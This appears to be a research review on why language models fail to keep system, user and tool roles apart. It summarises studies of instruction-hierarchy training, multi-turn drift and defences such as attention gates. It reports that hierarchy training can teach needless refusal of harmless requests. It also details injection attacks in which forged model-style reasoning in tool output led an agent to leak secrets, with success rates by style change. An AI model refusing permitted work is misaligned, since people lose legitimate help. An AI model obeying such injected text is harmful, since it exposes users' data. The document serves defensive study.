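$$A_i = A_{i-1}\cap C_i,\quad\text{unless that set is empty, in which case}\quad A_i = A_{i-1}$$

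If the system message requires French and the user asks for a one-word answer, an acceptable reply is a single French word. If the user asks for English, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's instruction and reply in French.

They trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good replies. Each task had a simple higher-ranking instruction, such as to include a certain word, and a short program that checked the reply. During training, another model wrote lower-ranking messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, and could revise them after seeing whether they worked.

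| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Correct when system and user conflict | 84% | 95% |
| Correct when system and developer conflict | 86% | 86% |
| Correct on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Tasks broken by people who could refine their attacks | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 model | 71% | 66% |

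The gains carried over to attacks that insert a fake system message, and the training did not consist of memorising a fixed list of attacks. But the trained model handled conflicts between system and developer instructions no better than before, and people still broke more than a tenth of the tasks, making an average of 52 attempts per task against it.

The study also shows that hierarchy training can easily reward refusal. Some of its tasks penalise the model for refusing harmless requests that look forbidden. Without those tasks, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. The same shortcut of refusing anything that looks forbidden could explain Wang and colleagues' result, and it depends on the content of the training data rather than on how developers pack it.

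Role confusion also explains only some hierarchy failures. Ye and colleagues used role probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions gpt-oss-20b would follow. The probes scored 0.74, which is far from perfect but better than the 0.60 from predictions based on the overall size of the model's internal activations. In the cases the probes missed, the model may represent the roles correctly and still fail to act on them.

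### Conflicts that last several turns

Some packing errors should do most harm after the first turn, making a model follow the system message less closely as a conversation goes on. Splitting a conversation across training sequences can separate later replies from the system message, as can an attention mask that resets at every turn. Packing single-turn conversations together without masking them from each other could also teach a model to disregard earlier text.

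*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared conflicts between instructions in single-turn and multi-turn conversations. The table gives accuracy at following the hierarchy and, for comparison, includes tests in which the instructions agree. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) is a defence that marks each token's role. VerIH trains a model to reason about conflicts before answering.

| Model | Conflict, one turn | Conflict, several turns | Agreement, one turn | Agreement, several turns |
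|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.1% | 31.2% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ISE | 26.8% | 12.6% | 42.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.3% | 23.1% | 71.0% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7% | 25.8% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B with VerIH | 47.6% | 51.7% | 84.6% | 86.3% |

Accuracy fell by more than half with ISE and by about a quarter in Qwen3-4B, but it doubled in the ordinary Llama model and rose slightly with VerIH. Longer conversations alone did little harm to the ordinary models when the system and user instructions agreed. That comparison is limited, though, because a model can sometimes succeed in such cases by following only the user.

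To find out which role had most effect on a reply, Liu and colleagues removed each role's text from the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the whole prompt and $\mathcal{P}\setminus R$ is the prompt without the text of role $R$, the influence of that role is

$$I(R)=\mathrm{JSD}\big(P(\cdot\mid\mathcal{P})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid\mathcal{P}\setminus R)\big)$$

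JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. With ISE, the system message usually had more influence than the user message in single-turn conversations where the model followed the hierarchy. This was not the case in multi-turn conversations, even when the model gave the right answer.

Liu and colleagues link this to the earlier turns. Models are good at continuing patterns, and earlier turns that reinforce the user's preferred format create a pattern that conflicts with the system message. Accuracy with ISE was lowest when the user contradicted the system message both earlier in the conversation and in the latest turn.

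The paper's own method, IHDec, works while the model is generating text. When a lower-ranking role has more influence than a higher-ranking one, IHDec raises the probability of tokens that the higher-ranking text makes more likely. This increased Llama's average accuracy in conflicts from 23.2% to 51.4% without changing its weights. The model could therefore follow the system message much more often than it did, provided the software supplied the ranking of the roles.

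Testing models on conversations with several neutral turns after the system message would distinguish a packing error from copying. A model that had learned from packing to neglect distant text should follow the system message less often after these turns, whereas one that was copying its earlier replies should follow it about as often. The main test's multi-turn conflicts cannot distinguish the two, because the user always contradicted the system message at an earlier turn and errors would be expected under either explanation.

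The ordinary Llama result doesn't fit well with any simple packing explanation, since a general tendency to neglect the system message should not make the model better in longer conversations. The drop with ISE is also hard to attribute to packing, because the ordinary version of the same model improved. A more direct possible explanation is ISE's extra training or its effect on how the model processes a conversation.

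### Injected text that poses as another speaker

Ye and colleagues provide the most direct evidence linking role confusion to successful attacks. They varied the Userness of a hidden command by framing it in 212 ways, then tested whether an agent running gpt-oss-20b would obey it and send out a file of secrets.

Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the commands in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The framings that named the user as the source tended to have high Userness, so the researchers checked whether the relationship held after accounting for the role each framing claimed. Their fitted model for the probability $p$ of success is

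$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-2.16+6.01\,U+0.84\,D_{\text{user}}-0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

where $U$ is Userness from 0 to 1, and each $D$ equals 1 if the framing claims that role and 0 otherwise. For a framing that claims to come from the assistant, both are 0. Raising its Userness from 10% to 50% would raise the predicted success rate from 17% to 70%.

This is strong evidence that the probe measures something relevant to the attack, but it doesn't prove that Userness causes the agent to obey. A framing could make a command look more like a current request, which might raise both its Userness and its chance of success. All 1,000 attempts also used the same model and command.

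Ye and colleagues came closer to showing cause by changing the style of an attack while keeping its argument. The attack added text that imitated a model's private reasoning and concluded that a harmful request was acceptable. Across six OpenAI models, this forged reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time, while harmful requests alone and standard attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Rewriting the forged reasoning in ordinary prose reduced its success rate to 10%.

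The effects of smaller style changes ranked in the same order as the probe readings reported earlier. In gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. Removing "we" and "us" lowered this to 58%, replacing "The user" lowered it to 42%, and turning clipped sentences into normal prose lowered it to 26%. Replacing plausible justifications with absurd ones barely changed the success rate, from 63% to 60%. The models seem to have accepted the conclusion because it sounded like their own reasoning, regardless of the argument's quality.

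The same method worked against agents. Ordinary injected commands succeeded 26% of the time in one model and at most 2% of the time in the others. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%. In gpt-oss-20b, the average probe reading for the forged text was 84% reasoning and 11% tool output, although the text arrived in a tool message.

Packing could encourage this reliance on style by separating messages from their role tags. If a pack starts partway through a user's message, only the content and style of the text indicate who wrote it. Such cases may be common in pipelines that cut conversations at fixed lengths, but it is unknown whether training on them makes models more vulnerable to injected text.

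Unmasked packing might also cause role failures by teaching a model to follow the latest text that resembles a system message. Such a model could obey a fake system message in a web page. Researchers could test this by running the same attack on models trained with and without a document mask, but no one appears to have published such a test.

The rival explanation based on training data has much stronger support. When Edelman and colleagues changed only the kinds of attack in the fine-tuning data, Qwen3.5-27B relied on a different cue. Data in which tags and style always agree could therefore teach a model to rely on style even if every packed conversation is complete.

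Another explanation is that transformers put instructions and data in the same embedding space, so nothing in the architecture keeps them apart. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares prompt injection to a buffer overflow, an attack that works because computers keep programs and data in shared memory. The paper predicts that a good defence will combine several layers, including one in the architecture that separates instructions from data. But nearly all chat models use shared embeddings, so this can't explain why some resist these attacks far better than others.

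### Defences that mark every token

If role tags are too weak a signal, as Wang and colleagues suggested, marking every token inside a message should help. Their gap in the position IDs did this indirectly and improved most scores. Two other defences change the token embeddings, the vectors that the model receives as input. Write $E(x_t)$ for the ordinary embedding of token $x_t$ and $r_t$ for its role. ISE adds a learned vector $S(r_t)$ for the role:

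$$e_t=E(x_t)+S(r_t)$$

ASIDE instead rotates the embeddings of untrusted data by a fixed amount and leaves the others alone:

$$e_t=\begin{cases}Q\,E(x_t) & \text{if } x_t \text{ is untrusted data}\\ E(x_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $Q$ is the rotation. Both methods mark the source of every token in a message, so a missing or distant boundary tag should matter less.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, ISE raised accuracy in single-turn conflicts but lowered it in multi-turn conflicts and when the instructions agreed. Permanently marking every token with its role was therefore not enough to make the model use roles properly.

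In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a version of gpt-oss-20b with ASIDE completed only 10% of the legitimate tasks on AgentDojo, a test of agents exposed to injected text, because it used tools poorly. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the ASIDE version matched the original model when the prompt contained no examples, but with five examples it scored 52.1%, compared with 68.3% for the original.

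Shilov and colleagues' own defence changes attention instead of embeddings. The software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. Each attention head has a learned gate for every pair of labels, which controls how much a token with one label can attend to a token with the other. If $c_i$ is the label of token $i$, $\ell_{ij}$ is the usual attention score and $\sigma(g)$ is a gate value between 0 and 1, the new attention weight is

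$$\tilde a_{ij}=\frac{\sigma(g_{c_i,c_j})\,e^{\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}\sigma(g_{c_i,c_m})\,e^{\ell_{im}}}$$

If a head gives equal scores to one trusted token and one untrusted token, each receives half of its attention without gates. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the trusted token receives 91% and the untrusted one 9%. A gate of exactly zero would block the untrusted token completely, as a document mask blocks tokens from other documents. The gates are in effect a soft mask between sources, and each head can have a different one. Some heads can therefore still attend to a web page while the heads that affect which instructions the model follows give it little attention.

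The researchers compared the gates with SecAlign, the training method behind the *Meta-SecAlign* models. Both defences use the same kind of training data, in which the preferred reply obeys the user's instruction and the rejected reply obeys an injected one. To attack the models, the researchers trained another model to rewrite malicious instructions until they worked. The table gives each model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and the highest success rate of any attacker against it.

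| Model | Attack success | MMLU-Pro, no examples | MMLU-Pro, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | 85% | 71.6% | 59.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b with gates | 10% | 72.3% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 82% | 68.6% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with gates | 1% | 67.9% | 54.8% |

The gates have only 46,080 trainable values in the Llama model, and each gate depends on the labels of two tokens rather than on their words, so the gates can't memorise what an attack looks like. Their success suggests that enforcing the source of each token can protect a model in ways that training it to recognise attacks does not.

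The scores probably make the gates look somewhat stronger than they are. An attacker trained directly against the gated version of gpt-oss-20b succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. Shilov and colleagues still reached a 50% success rate using an attack with full access to the model's weights, although this took about three times as much computation as against the original model.

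SecAlign's difficulty with examples may come from the format of its training data. Shilov and colleagues note that all three defences they tested were trained on single-turn conversations. In a test with three independent requests, the Llama model with SecAlign became much less likely to follow the user's instructions after processing untrusted text, while the gated and original models stayed close to 100%. They suspect that broad fine-tuning on a narrow format taught SecAlign and ASIDE behaviours that don't suit other formats. Packing could make a narrow training format more harmful, as it did for one set of single-turn conversations in *Packing Analysis*, but neither study tests this for defences.

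These results partly support the idea that boundary tags are too weak. The gates show that a model can benefit when software enforces roles at every token, but ISE and ASIDE show that a model may not use an added mark well. Guo and colleagues' training improved robustness with ordinary role tags, so the tags can carry enough information when training rewards the model for using them.

None of the defences shows why the original models hadn't learned to use the tags well, because stronger role signals would help whether the cause was packing, one-sided training data or shared embeddings. The gates also don't stop models from confusing their own words with the user's, or from failing to rank the system message above the user's messages. In the usual set-up, the gates treat all three as trusted.

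The table separates the two steps that each packing explanation requires. "Measured" means an experiment has tested the link, although usually in only a few models.

| Failure | Possible packing path | Does packing create the habit? | Does the habit cause the failure? | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes its own words for the user's | Cuts and turn masks give it too little practice at linking text to its author | Inferred | Inferred. Ranjan and colleagues measured poor attribution but not its cause | The harness runs the model without human input, and the model writes the missing reply (inferred from user reports and Anthropic's fix) |
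| The model ignores a system instruction that comes late | A document mask rewards it for treating whatever comes first as the system message | Inferred | Measured. Wang and colleagues moved the instruction away from the start and the model stopped following it | Hierarchy training that rewards refusal or ignores some kinds of conflict (effect of training measured by Guo and colleagues) |
| The system message loses force over several turns | Cuts, turn masks or unrelated earlier conversations teach the model to neglect distant text | Partly measured. Packs of single-turn conversations lowered one score on prompts with worked examples | Inferred | The model copies a pattern set by earlier turns (proposed by Liu and colleagues, with indirect evidence) |
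| Injected text poses as another speaker | Cuts remove role tags and leave style as the main cue | Inferred | Measured in part. Ye and colleagues changed the style of attacks, and both the probe readings and the success rates fell | Training data in which tags and style always agree (effect of data on the chosen cue measured by Edelman and colleagues) |
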